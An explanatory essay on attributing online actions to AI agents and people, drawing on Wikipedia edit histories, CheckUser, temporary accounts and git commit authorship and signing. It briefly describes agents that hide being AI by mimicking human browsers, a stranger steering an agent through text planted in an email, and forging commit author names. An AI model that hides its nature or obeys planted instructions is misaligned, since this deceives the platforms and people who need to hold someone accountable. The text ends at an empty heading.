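# Attributing actions to AI agents: the record of wikis, git and content credentials

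## What it takes to say who did something online

Attribution means linking an observed action to the agent, operator or person responsible for it. Online, the action may be an edit to an encyclopedia article, a change to a program's code, a purchase or a break-in. The evidence usually begins with a computer record made at the time that names an account. Linking that account to a person was hard before AI, and AI agents that act under people's accounts make it harder. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were released or gained major new powers to act in 2024 or 2025.

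An *AI agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it acts (edits, sends, buys) as well as writes. Its *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and logs the calls that agents make to it. An *account* is the login or key under which a platform records an action, and a *session* is one continuous run of an agent, with its own instructions and transcript. These don't correspond one to one. An operator may hold several accounts, and a hundred sessions may run under one account in a day. The provider may also have no dealings with the platform where the agent acts.

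### One changed date

Take an invented case. Maria's firm keeps a project plan on a shared page. At 14:02 on a Thursday the delivery date moves from 3 June to 10 June, and the page's history gains a line with the time, the change and the account name "Maria". A haulier who had lorries booked for the 3rd wants to know who did this. That is really five questions:

1. Which account or key made the change?
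2. Was a person or an agent acting?
3. If it was an agent, which one: what model, what software, which session?
4. Who is its operator?
5. Who decided on this act?

A reader can answer the first question from the history line. The line would look the same whether Maria typed the new date, a colleague typed it at her unlocked laptop, a thief typed it after logging in with her password, or an agent in her browser made the change while she was at lunch.

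The platform may also have kept the IP address, the number that marks where a connection joins the network. *Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2011) compares it to a street address, which indicates a location but not who lives there. All the computers behind a home router share one. An investigator can often use an internet company's billing records to trace the address to a household, which is why Clark and Landau thought IP addresses more useful than their reputation suggests. But this doesn't identify the person responsible. As a senior FBI official told Landau, "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person." Now that AI agents can also operate computers, an investigator can trace an action to Maria's own laptop and still not know whether she took it herself.

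Could the platform simply see that an agent was at work? Often not. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the system is an AI for 21 of their 30 agents. Six of the 30 send web requests that carry a label like that of the Chrome browser, from home or local addresses, so that to a website they resemble a person browsing. (The index rests on public documents and emails with developers, without tests, so some of the 21 may disclose in practice.)

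Even if the haulier learns that it was an agent, and which product, that narrows things very little, because many customers may be running the same product at 14:02 with different instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 to sign its web requests, which lets a site confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but not which customer set the task. Identifying the customer requires finding the session, which outsiders can't see. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes people who can observe the harm an agent did but cannot identify the session or account behind it at the provider. Even if the provider finds the right session, that identifies only a customer's account, and someone still has to find out who was using it.

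Suppose the customer was Maria, and she is the operator. If she told the agent to move the date to 10 June, she clearly decided to move it. If she told it on Monday to keep the plan in line with the supplier's emails, and it misread one on Thursday, she set the policy, but nobody chose 10 June. If a stranger planted text in an email that steered the agent, the decision was arguably the stranger's, even though every record up to this point leads to Maria.

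Courts have begun to face this problem in cases with more money at stake. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon. As Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next, so each step depends on both the user's request and the servers' response. On 4 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that it is the user who enters Amazon's computers, with the agent as a tool. The court left that ruling in place in September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction and the meaning of "access" in two computer-crime statutes. It did not set a general rule for who decided on an agent's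 actions, and the architecture the court described would make such a rule hard to write.

In most versions of Maria's story, nobody forged anything. The account was hers, the time was right, and the platform wrote the line itself. The record is authentic, but it still misleads anyone who reads "the account Maria" as "Maria". Thieves have long relied on this misreading, and Clark and Landau describe criminals who log in with stolen credentials to lay a false trail.

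### Identification, authentication, attribution, accountability

The *Glossary* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines on digital identity opens by cautioning that many of the terms lack a single, consistent definition. People conflate four words in particular when they talk about agents.

*Identification* picks out one party from all the others, for example by a username or serial number. *Authentication* checks that whoever is acting controls a given account or key, for example by asking for Maria's password. Neither requires the name "Maria" to belong to a particular person. NIST (2025) sets separate requirements for authentication and for identity proofing, the step that ties an account to a real person. A website that skips proofing can still correctly authenticate accounts with made-up names. *Attribution* starts from an act that has already happened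 and works out who did it. *Accountability* means that someone has to answer for the act by explaining it, repairing the damage, paying compensation or stopping.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines accountability narrowly for acts with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract. There must be a reliable way to trace the agent's act to a particular person or company that the law can hold responsible. Tracing must require a proper legal procedure, so the name can stay hidden until then. The paper contrasts this with three other ideas of accountability, including constant observation of agents and public reputation. It argues that all three are useful but none is enough alone for acts of this kind. A bad reputation, for example, doesn't compensate the person the agent harmed. This seems right for the haulier, who wants the cost of the lorries back and doesn't care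 about Maria's standing among users of shared pages.

How far someone must go through the five questions depends on what they want to do. Maria's colleagues can restore the old date without attributing the edit to anyone, and they need to know only the account to stop a run of bad edits. Clark and Landau made the same point about floods of traffic from hijacked computers. A victim can weaken the attack by blocking the machines that send the traffic, and can tolerate blocking a few innocent ones for some minutes. Punishing the attacker requires identifying a person and having evidence fit for a court, but it isn't urgent.

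Clark and Landau thought it would be a mistake to attach a verified personal identity to everything that crosses the network. American officials were asking for something like this around 2010. Serious attackers break into one computer to attack others from it, so the traffic would carry another victim's identity. Countries would issue the credentials with very uneven care, and some would not help with an investigation anyway. Journalists, dissidents, patients looking up an illness and intelligence services would also lose the ability to act anonymously. The first of these objections applies to agents almost unchanged, because an agent that works inside somebody else's account shows up under that person's verified name.

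### What agents add

Giving agents a person's own personal or work credentials has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of August 2026, and a business may then struggle to tell the agent from the human. Platforms often log a call that an agent makes on a user's behalf exactly as they log the user's own, according to South (2025) in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. South calls this impersonation and wants it replaced with delegation, in which the user gives the agent limited authority in a form that others can check, and the log names both the user and the agent.

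There is a case for letting an agent use a person's account. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes an agent as a proxy that acts for the account holder, within the scope of her permission, and gains no right of its own to enter the platform. On that view, "Maria" is the correct entry in the page's history, as it would be if she had dictated the change to an assistant. The entry correctly shows whose authority the agent used, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the wrong date was Maria's slip or a fault in the agent that other customers will soon run into.

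Each human colleague is also a single person who can still answer questions a week later. An AI model, by contrast, runs in many sessions at once, under different instructions. A session may last minutes, and once it closes, the transcript may be the only thing left to examine. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. A fixed identity builds up a track record but combines unrelated sessions. An identity that lasts for one task identifies the session, but is useless afterward unless someone recorded what it referred to.

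They also ask how to tie an agent's act back to a human's authorisation, so that nobody can later deny it. These questions are still open. Galluzzo noted in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The first phase of the project the paper proposes covers only agents inside organisations that control them, and leaves agents from unvetted outside sources for later. If Maria's page were open to the public, the haulier's problem would fall under that later work.

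Some agents start other agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one model launches 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and hands part of the job to several open models. The paper argues that if something goes wrong, even an ordinary negligence case can't go straight to the human at the top without first identifying which AI acted. The bad decision may have come from a sub-agent several steps down, and until someone has identified that sub-agent and the human who sent it, nobody can assess whether any human was careless.

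Having a person approve each important step would at least record who decided. But NIST cautions in its post against relying on this, because people who face a stream of requests learn to click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. If Maria approved forty changes that Thursday, the entry showing her approval of the new date is authentic but poor evidence that she read it.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and logs

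Attempts to keep better records mostly draw on the same few tools, and each of them proves something narrower than its name suggests.

A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a *hash*. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. The function is considered secure if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. If Maria's firm recorded the plan's hash at noon, anyone can hash the page again at three o'clock and see that it has changed. The hash doesn't show what changed or who changed it.

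A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can check. The signer's software generates a linked pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It typically signs data by hashing it and running a calculation on the hash with the secret key. Anyone can check the signature by running a second calculation on the data, the signature and the public key, which succeeds only if all three belong together. A successful check shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this data, but not who had the key or whether the data is true. If Maria's agent runs on her laptop and can use her key, no test can distinguish its signatures from hers.

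Many agents use something weaker, an API key or an access token, which is a string the software sends with each request. As NIST's post notes, a fixed key of this kind doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it.

A public key is only a long number, so a checker needs some reason to believe that it is Maria's. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an issuer the checker already trusts, that the key belongs to a particular name until a particular date. The checker then relies on the issuer's checks, which may be thorough or may consist only of emailing a link. If Maria loses her laptop, the issuer can *revoke* the certificate by publishing notice that nobody should rely on it, but this protects only checkers who look for the notice. If a thief copied the key on Monday and Maria noticed on Friday, her signatures from the week before are still good, but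 the thief can put last week's date on anything he signs. To tell her signatures from his, a checker needs evidence of time that the signer doesn't control, such as a timestamp signed by another party.

A *log* is a list of events that a system records as they happen. Whoever controls an ordinary log can rewrite it. One defence is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry changes its hash and breaks its link to the later entries. Git, which programmers use to record changes to code, chains its commits (the recorded changes) in this way, and the manifests of the C2PA standard use hashes and signatures to attach a history to a photograph or video. Someone can detect tampering with a chain only if they kept a copy of an earlier hash, because the log's keeper could otherwise rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards. A chain also cannot recover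 events that the system never recorded.

Maria's activity on Thursday may have left traces in several logs. The page's history shows the account and the time to the minute. The firm's network log may show which machine was used. If there was an agent, the provider's log may include the session and the instructions that she or someone else gave it. The haulier can see at most the page's history. Linking the logs requires a detail that appears in more than one, such as a time or an odd phrase, and the cooperation of whoever keeps each log.

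## Wikis: a public history of every edit, 2001 to 2025

A wiki is a website whose readers can edit its pages in their browsers. The best known is Wikipedia, an encyclopedia that opened in 2001. Its articles have the same kind of history as Maria's project plan, except that the history is public and almost anyone can add to it.

Each time someone saves an article, the software stores a new *revision* containing the full text, not just the changes, as Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta (2017) explain in *TokTrack*. It also stores the time, the name of the editor's account and any comment the editor left. For editors who hadn't logged in, the English edition showed an IP address in place of a name until November 2025. Editors undo an edit by saving the earlier text as a new revision, so the removed text stays in the history, along with the names of the accounts that added and removed it.

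A public history of every edit let Wikipedia accept edits from strangers without asking who they were. If a vandal ruins a page, the next reader can restore it with a click, and neither needs to know anything about the other. *WPTokens* (Joubert, 2026) measures how often this happens in the French edition by comparing hashes. A revision with the same hash as one of the 15 before it restores that earlier text and undoes everything in between. By this measure, editors undid 5.3% of the 153.6 million revisions made to French articles between August 2001 and April 2026. The true share is higher because the method misses partial reversals and repairs by hand. People without accounts made 15.4% of all the revisions, so shutting them out would have deprived the encyclopedia of a good deal of work.

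Registering doesn't require proof of identity either. According to Wikipedia's page *Why create an account?*, it gives an editor a fixed identity within Wikipedia, under which they can earn trust through a history of good edits. An editor who has done ten years of careful work under one account has a reputation to lose, even if nobody knows who they are. But the system still depends on somebody noticing bad edits.

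### Tracing an address: the Seigenthaler hoax and WikiScanner

On 26 May 2005, a visitor without an account posted a biography on Wikipedia of John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor who had once worked for Robert Kennedy. It falsely stated that he had briefly been a suspect in the assassinations of both Kennedy brothers. Three days later, another editor corrected a spelling mistake and left the rest alone. Nobody changed the text again until 23 September, when a second visitor without an account replaced it with a different biography and left the comment "This is the correct bio. The previous entry was bogus." *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005), published in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, the Signpost, describes these edits.

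Seigenthaler wanted to know who had written the first one. He found an IP address in the history and traced it to a customer of the internet company BellSouth. Seigenthaler (2005) recounted in *A false Wikipedia 'biography'* that BellSouth would name the customer only under a subpoena. To get one, he would have had to sue an unnamed defendant, which he chose not to do.

*A Little Sleuthing Unmasks Writer of Wikipedia Prank* (2005), a New York Times report by Katharine Seelye, describes how Daniel Brandt, a critic of Wikipedia, got further. He used online tools to trace the IP address to a small delivery company in Nashville. He learned nothing definite by phone, but when he emailed the company to ask about its courier services, the reply came from the same IP address as the hoax. After a reporter also called, an operations manager hand-delivered a letter of confession to Seigenthaler. The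 manager said he had meant to shock a colleague and had thought Wikipedia was a joke site.

The public record led to a company, and Brandt's email strengthened that link, but identifying the man took a confession.

The case also shows that the people who run the site can remove parts of its history. In October, an administrator (a volunteer with extra powers) deleted the false biography from the public history at the request of Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales. The administrator also deleted its replacement, which the second visitor had copied from another website, so the history then began with the next editor's work. Deleting the text was kind to Seigenthaler, but it also hid the evidence from the public.

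English Wikipedia responded in December 2005 by letting only registered users create new articles. This probably slowed down casual pranksters, but it didn't help identify them. It arguably made them harder to trace, because the public history shows a registered editor's chosen name instead of an IP address. If the hoaxer had registered an account, Brandt would have had no IP address to trace.

In August 2007 a programmer named Virgil Griffith did Brandt's kind of search on a large scale. His website, WikiScanner, used Wikipedia's published database copies to collect 34 million edits made since February 2002 by people who hadn't logged in. It then looked up each IP address in a commercial database of who owns which addresses. Griffith matched the edits to 187,529 organisations. Anyone could type in a company's name and read what people on its network had changed. Reporters soon found edits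 from the networks of the CIA, the Vatican, the voting-machine maker Diebold and several of their own newspapers. Most of the edits were harmless, but some removed criticism of the organisation they came from.

Griffith cautioned that a match proved only that an edit came through an organisation's network. The editor might be a press officer on instructions, a bored clerk, a visitor at a public terminal or an intruder. The match itself could also be disputed. When WikiScanner linked 126 edits to Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the department's head said another customer of the same internet company had made them. A later program, CongressEdits, began posting every edit from the US Congress's addresses to Twitter in 2014. It could not show whether congressional staff had made an edit, because journalists, lobbyists and tourists also use that network.

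This level of attribution was often enough to embarrass an institution, and it may have discouraged some people from editing at work, but it could not show that the institution had decided to make an edit. WikiScanner also did not cover edits by registered users, so an organisation could open an account and keep making its article more flattering without the tool detecting it.

### Sock puppets and CheckUser

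A user can also open several accounts. A *sock puppet* is an account whose user hides that they already have another. One person can use sock puppets to look like a majority in a dispute, or to return unrecognized after a block. In 2013, editors of the English Wikipedia found and blocked about 250 accounts connected with Wiki-PR, a firm that edited Wikipedia for paying clients.

Editors uncovered a larger ring in 2015. The people behind it searched for articles that volunteers had rejected or deleted, often because they read like advertising. They then approached the businesses and individuals the articles described, sometimes posing as Wikipedia administrators, and demanded money to publish the articles and protect them from deletion. After a two-month investigation, administrators blocked 381 accounts and deleted more than 200 articles. Editors called the case Orangemoody, after the first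 account they had uncovered.

Like the history of Maria's page, the histories of those articles were authentic, but readers couldn't see from them that accounts with different names belonged together. A tool called *CheckUser* helps to determine whether accounts are linked in this way.

For a limited time, Wikipedia's servers keep the IP address and some browser details behind each registered user's edits. A few trusted volunteers, called checkusers, can list the addresses that an account has used, or the accounts that have used an address or a range of neighbouring ones. Suppose an account called Heron praises a company's article and an account called Linnet backs it up in every argument. If a checkuser finds both on one home connection with the same unusual browser version, that is grounds for suspicion. To help decide whether one person runs both accounts, the checkuser then looks at whether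 they make the same spelling mistakes, format references in the same odd way, and never edit at the same moment.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Heron and Linnet might belong to a married couple, or to two students in one hall of residence. One person using a laptop at home and a phone on a mobile network can look like two people, and someone who routes their traffic through other people's computers can look like many. If the person behind Heron pays a friend in another city to run Linnet, the data will correctly show two people but won't show that one of them makes the decisions. The data is also kept for only 90 days, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of the foundation that runs Wikipedia. After that, investigators can compare a new account with an inactive one only by style.

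This is why 381 is a count of accounts. Administrators suspected that many of the accounts belonged to one group, but they could block them all without knowing the number or names of the people in it.

Outsiders also have to trust the checkusers, because they can't see the evidence. The software logs every check, and a commission hears complaints. In 2015 a British checkuser publicly linked an account to the chairman of the Conservative Party, who denied the connection. Wikipedia's reviewers found the evidence tenuous and the disclosure unjustified, and the checkuser lost access to the tool. In the Croatian edition, a group of administrators who had taken control got one of their members appointed as a checkuser, who then fabricated data to clear another member.

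### Bots with a named operator

Programs have edited Wikipedia almost from the start. These *bots* repair links, remove obvious vandalism and do other chores faster than any volunteer could, so one bad instruction can quickly damage thousands of pages. The English edition's bot policy addresses this risk by making someone responsible for a bot's edits before it makes them.

Anyone who wants to run a bot first files a public request describing the task. A group of experienced volunteers discusses it, usually allows a short trial, checks the trial edits and then approves only that task. The bot must edit from its own account, normally one with "bot" in the name, and the account's page must identify the operator. The operator has to answer questions about the edits and repair any damage. If the bot malfunctions, an administrator can block its account without blocking the operator, who can still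 edit and explain.

If a bot is approved, a stranger can therefore answer most of the questions that the haulier in Maria's case could not. The history shows which account made the edit, the account's name shows that a program was acting, the approval page describes what the program was supposed to do, and the user page leads to the operator. The separate account matters most, because it keeps the bot's edits apart from the operator's own.

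Operators are usually pseudonymous too, so the scheme holds them accountable only inside Wikipedia, where they can lose permission to run bots or to edit. A more serious limit is that it covers only people who declare themselves. An undeclared program that works slowly and varies its comments leaves little evidence that it is a program. The policy partly reflects this, since in disputes over fast, careless editing, editors are responsible whether or not they used a program. That rule is sensible for deciding whom to block, but it leaves unresolved whether a person or a program made the edits. Volunteers had the same difficulty with the undeclared AI agents they found on wikis in 2026.

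### From revisions to words

Even with a complete history, it is laborious for a reader who doubts a sentence to find which of an article's 10,000 revisions introduced it. The obvious method compares each revision with the one before and credits new words to whoever saved them, but if a vandal blanks the page, it credits the whole article to the editor who restores it.

WikiWho, an algorithm that Fabian Flöck and Maribel Acosta published in 2014, avoids this by looking back through the entire history. Flöck (2016), in *Making Social Dynamics and Content Evolution Transparent in Collaboratively Written Text*, gives an example with three revisions:

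- Revision 0: "One house."
- Revision 1: "One house. Two trees."
- Revision 2: "One house. Three trees."

The algorithm splits each revision into paragraphs, the paragraphs into sentences and the sentences into words and punctuation marks. It hashes the paragraphs and sentences and checks whether they appeared in any earlier revision. In revision 2 it finds "One house." from revision 0, so those words keep their original label. It compares only the remaining text, word by word, with the unmatched text from the previous revision. Comparing "Three trees." with "Two trees." shows that "trees" and the full stop survived from revision 1 and that "Three" is new. The finished text therefore contains words from three revisions. If a vandal deleted it all and someone put it back, the labels would stay the same.

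To test the method, three researchers traced 240 randomly chosen words and symbols by hand through the histories of 40 articles, and paid crowd workers checked their answers. WikiWho found the right revision for 95% of the 218 that remained after some exclusions, against 77% for the leading earlier algorithm. The difference came mostly from articles with long histories, and WikiWho's accuracy was 97% in those with over 10,000 revisions. As Flöck acknowledges, these figures are probably slightly too high for both algorithms, because he left out the few words whose origin people couldn't agree on, and a word may have no correct origin when someone rewrites a sentence gradually.

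Flöck and colleagues later ran an extended version over every article then in the English Wikipedia. The run took about 25 days on one server and labelled 13.5 billion words and symbols, including ones that editors had since deleted.

WikiWho finds the revision in which a word first appeared in an article, but the editor who made that revision may not be the word's author. On the Seigenthaler page, a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early". WikiWho treats a respelled word as a new one, so it would credit that word to the volunteer, who had no part in the hoax. It would also credit the visitor who pasted in the second biography with text that somebody else had written for another website. The same problem arises when an account holder copies text from a chatbot. Once the administrator had deleted both versions from the public history, an algorithm that works from that history couldn't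 have traced them.

Joubert tracks whole sentences, which handles small corrections better. Two sentences count as the same if they differ by no more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). To get the score, Joubert doubles the number of matching characters, divides by the combined length of the two sentences, and subtracts the result from 1. In a made-up example, Alice writes that nationalism is a political principle and Bob changes this to a political ideology. In French the two versions score 0.14, so the database records one sentence, which Alice added and Bob updated. But Joubert hasn't yet checked the 0.5 cut-off against human judgements, and the method loses track of a sentence when somebody moves it to another article.

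### Temporary accounts

Publishing the IP addresses of people who hadn't logged in helped volunteers stop vandals and made WikiScanner possible, but it also exposed everyone else who edited without logging in. An early proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator objected that the software showed these addresses "to everyone forever", which could embarrass editors, reveal who they were or help a repressive government prosecute them. Seigenthaler had hoped to use an address to sue for defamation, and Wikimedia's lawyers told volunteers in January 2025 that a visible address could help someone do that, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia prepares for increase in threats to US editors*.

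On 4 November 2025 the English edition stopped showing IP addresses for new edits, after more than a thousand other wikis had done so. When somebody edits without logging in, the software now creates a *temporary account* and shows its name in the history. *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) gives the example "~2025-01234-78". A cookie, a small file stored in the person's browser, links their later edits to the same account. *Temporary account IP viewer* explains that the cookie expires three months after the first edit, and that the same person gets a different account in another browser or on another device.

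This is a better identifier in one respect. Two pupils who edit from the same school now have different names, whereas the old system made them look like one editor. Someone who carries a laptop from home to a café now keeps the same name instead of looking like two editors. But a person who clears the browser's cookies immediately appears to be a new editor, so the name labels a period of activity more than a person.

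Administrators and some approved volunteers can still see the addresses. The Wikimedia Foundation's minimum for approval is roughly six months' membership, 300 edits and some activity in the past year. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that since December 2025 the privacy policy has explicitly limited their use of the addresses to investigating and stopping abuse.

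To see whether hiding IP addresses made vandalism harder to fight, the Foundation's staff compared the periods before and after each launch with the same weeks in earlier years. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate the overall effects of the Temp Accounts minor pilot deployment* reports one clear change on the first dozen wikis to switch, in late 2024. Blocks of IP addresses fell from 35.3% of all blocks to 7.6%, although the share had risen at that time of year in both comparison years. Administrators were blocking the temporary accounts instead. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots* reports that the share fell from 46.3% to 20.4% on 18 larger wikis that switched in June 2025, with no significant change in the number of edits, the total number of blocks or the proportion of logged-out edits that others reversed. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up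 investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* found much the same pattern for edits and blocks after the launch on the English and Spanish editions and two other large projects.

This is reassuring about the flood of vandalism that some volunteers had feared, but it is weaker evidence that blocks work as well as they did. The studies of the larger wikis covered only 30 days on each side of the launch, and the staff had no agreed measure of how well volunteers were coping with abuse. The number of blocks could also stay steady while the same few people kept coming back under new names. In a survey of 54 users on the first wikis, most of whom had extra powers, 81% were at least moderately satisfied, but 20% reported disruption to their work, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Temporary accounts*. Some complained that the tools for looking up addresses were confusing or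 inaccessible, and one request was for a way to see which temporary accounts were connected.

Outsiders have lost the most under the new system, because the public history no longer shows an address. Nobody can build a tool like WikiScanner for these edits, and Brandt could not have matched the delivery company's email to the hoax about Seigenthaler. A court order to the Foundation might still produce an address, but only within the retention period. The hoax stood for 120 days before anyone replaced it, so with a retention period of 90 days, the address behind it would have been gone for a month by then. Addresses on edits made before the switch remain public.

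## Git: certain content, claimed authors, 2005 to 2024

Programmers keep a similar history for code, mostly with git. Linus Torvalds wrote it in 2005 to manage work on Linux, an operating system whose thousands of contributors mostly never meet. Git stores a project's files and their history in a *repository*. Wikipedia's history sits on the Wikimedia Foundation's servers, where an administrator could remove the false Seigenthaler biography from public view. But anyone who copies a git repository normally gets the whole history, in a form that makes changes to past entries easy to detect. The author names in that history are far less reliable than the content.

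### What a commit contains

*The Git Object Model* takes apart a real commit from August 2007, in which somebody corrected a spelling mistake in git's own documentation. It has these parts:

- **Tree:** a hash that identifies all the project's files as they stood after the change.
- **Parent:** the hash of the previous commit.
- **Author:** Dave Watson, at 22:27 on 19 August in his time zone.
- **Committer:** Junio C Hamano, git's maintainer, just under four hours later.
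- **Message:** a one-line description of the correction, followed by the line "Signed-off-by: Junio C Hamano".

Watson wrote the change and Hamano added it to the history. Often one person does both.

Git identifies a commit by a hash of everything in it, as *Git's Core Data Model* explains. The hash covers the dates, so even changing the date of an old commit changes every later commit, as the programmer Ciro Santilli points out.

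Suppose Maria's firm moved its project plan into git, and the history has three commits, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

1. `a1f0` sets the delivery date to 3 June.
2. `b72e`, with parent `a1f0`, adds the haulier's phone number.
3. `c093`, with parent `b72e`, moves the date to 10 June.

A forger later alters the first commit so that the date appears to have been 10 June from the start. The altered commit gets a new hash, say `e554`, but the second commit still lists `a1f0` as its parent. To link the second commit to the altered one, the forger has to replace `a1f0` with `e554`. This changes the second commit's hash, so the third commit has to be updated too, and its hash also changes. A haulier who wrote down `c093` on the Thursday can tell that the history has changed, even without a copy of the files.

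The guarantee depends on the hash function, which in Git has mostly been SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and Git has since adopted a version of SHA-1 that detects that attack. Even a perfect hash function would not detect a false author name entered when the commit was made.

### One person's commit under another's name

Git takes the names and email addresses in a commit from settings that users type on their own computers, and the dates from the computer's clock. It doesn't check any of them. If Maria's colleague Tom enters her name and address in his settings and commits a change to the plan, the result looks like this:

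```
tree       9d3c
parent     c093
author     Maria <maria@firm.example>  Thu 14:02
committer  Maria <maria@firm.example>  Thu 14:02

Move delivery to 17 June
```

Tom's name appears nowhere. To share the commit, he has to *push* it (upload it) to the firm's server, which checks that his account has permission. The server may log which account pushed the commit, but git doesn't add this to the commit.

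GitHub, the most widely used website for hosting repositories, can make a false name more convincing because it links a commit to the profile of the user whose email address the commit carries. For *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) made a commit in a test repository with the address of Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating the outside code that a project uses. GitHub displayed it exactly like a genuine commit from the bot. GitHub also doesn't notify users when someone else pushes a commit with their address.

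GitHub would often be wrong if it credited every commit to whoever pushed it. Watson's correction, for example, reached the history through Hamano, who didn't write it. Holtgrave and colleagues looked at 437,211 commits that people and bots pushed to 7,546 repositories between April and July 2024. The same GitHub account was author, committer and pusher for only 30.1% of them. Mismatches in the rest can have innocent explanations, such as code review, bots and copies of projects hosted elsewhere, so they are weak evidence of forgery.

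The person GitHub credits can also change while the commit and its hash stay the same. In a larger sample of 25.9 million commits from 50,328 widely used projects, about 3 million had a committer's address that belonged to no GitHub account. According to Holtgrave and colleagues, any user could add such an address to their own account without showing that they owned it, and GitHub would then credit them with the old commits. A newcomer could use this to appear to have worked on a respected project for years.

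### Signing off

Many commit messages end with labelled lines called *trailers*, which some AI coding agents now add too. The best known is "Signed-off-by", followed by a name and an email address. Linux developers adopted it in 2004, when the company SCO was suing IBM over code in Linux and the project needed a better record of where its code came from.

A contributor who adds the sign-off line accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they wrote the code and have the right to submit it, that they based it on work whose licence allows this, or that they received it from someone who certified the same and have not modified it. In the version reproduced on the Embedded Linux Wiki, the contributor also agrees that the project may keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely, including the personal details in the sign-off.

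Maintainers who pass on a patch (a proposed change to the code) add their own lines below the author's. A commit to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, often ends with a list of the people who handled it. If a company later finds its own code in the kernel, it knows whom to ask. The list comes closer to accountability than anything else in an ordinary commit, because each person on it has accepted responsibility for something specific.

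But the line is plain text, and git can fill it in from the same settings as the author field. If Tom had signed off his commit, the line would have given Maria's name. For a long time the kernel's rules asked for real names, but nobody could check that the names were real. Readers discussed this in the comments on Edge's *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN. One reader had used the same pseudonym for about 30 years and probably cared more about its reputation than their legal name's. Another thought the real problem was throwaway identities, since "Phil Scott" in front of a random email address was no more reassuring than the address alone.

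### What the "Verified" badge checks

When committers *sign* a commit, as opposed to signing off on it, their software makes a digital signature over the files, names, dates and message. GitHub's *GPG signature verification* (2016) introduced a badge for commits whose signatures match a key the contributor has uploaded. GitHub also checks that the account holder has confirmed the committer's email address.

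If Tom signs the false commit with his own key, this check fails and GitHub marks the commit "Unverified". If he doesn't sign it, GitHub by default shows no badge, as with most genuine commits. Maria can turn on vigilant mode, which makes GitHub mark unsigned commits in her name as "Unverified".

Tom could also give his own name as committer, sign correctly and list Maria as the author. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* shows that this commit would count as "Verified", or as "Partially verified" if Maria had turned on vigilant mode. The signature is the committer's and doesn't show that the author agreed to anything.

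Once GitHub has verified a signature, it also keeps the commit marked "Verified" even if the owner later revokes the key. If a thief copies Maria's key, whatever he signs with it and pushes before she revokes it stays marked "Verified". But GitHub records when it checked each signature, and the thief can't backdate that record.

When someone edits a file or merges a proposed change on GitHub's website, GitHub makes the commit on its own servers and signs it with its own key. The badge then shows that GitHub made the commit for someone logged in to an account, and a thief with the account's password could get the same badge. This is the most common kind of signature, accounting for 2.96 million of the 4.06 million signed commits that Holtgrave and colleagues found.

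Users themselves had signed only about 5% of the commits made outside GitHub's website. Of all committers, 95.4% had never signed a commit, and only 2.0% had signed all of theirs. These figures cover many years and lean towards older projects. Signing has become more common, and by 2023 about half of new commits were signed, apparently including those signed by GitHub. But a missing signature is a warning only if the committer always signs, which very few people do.

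### Blame, squashing and rebasing

The command `git blame` prints a file with a commit, an author and a date beside each line. WikiWho does roughly the same for Wikipedia articles, but it looks for the revision where a word first appeared, while `git blame` shows the last commit that changed the line. If Ana writes a line that sends every order over £500 for approval and Ben later indents it by four spaces, `git blame` gives Ben's name by default. Options let the user ignore changes in spacing, follow moved lines or skip particular commits, but the user has to suspect the problem first. The command also takes the name from the author field, so it would attribute Tom's new delivery date to Maria.

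Many teams tidy their history before they publish it, for example by *squashing* several commits into one. This makes the history easier to read and search, but it removes the intermediate commits, which show who changed what and in what order. If Ana wrote a feature in nine commits and Ben fixed a mistake in a tenth, squashing leaves a single commit with the finished code. GitHub lists Ben as a co-author, but a reader can no longer tell which lines he wrote or that there had been a mistake.

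*Rebasing* copies a series of commits onto a different parent. The copies keep their authors but have new hashes, and the original signatures aren't valid for them. When a maintainer rebases a contribution on GitHub's website, the copies are unsigned. GitHub explains that it doesn't have the contributor's secret key and can't sign someone else's content with its own key. The originals may survive on somebody's computer, but people who copy the published history don't receive them.

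### PHP: the right accounts, an unknown person

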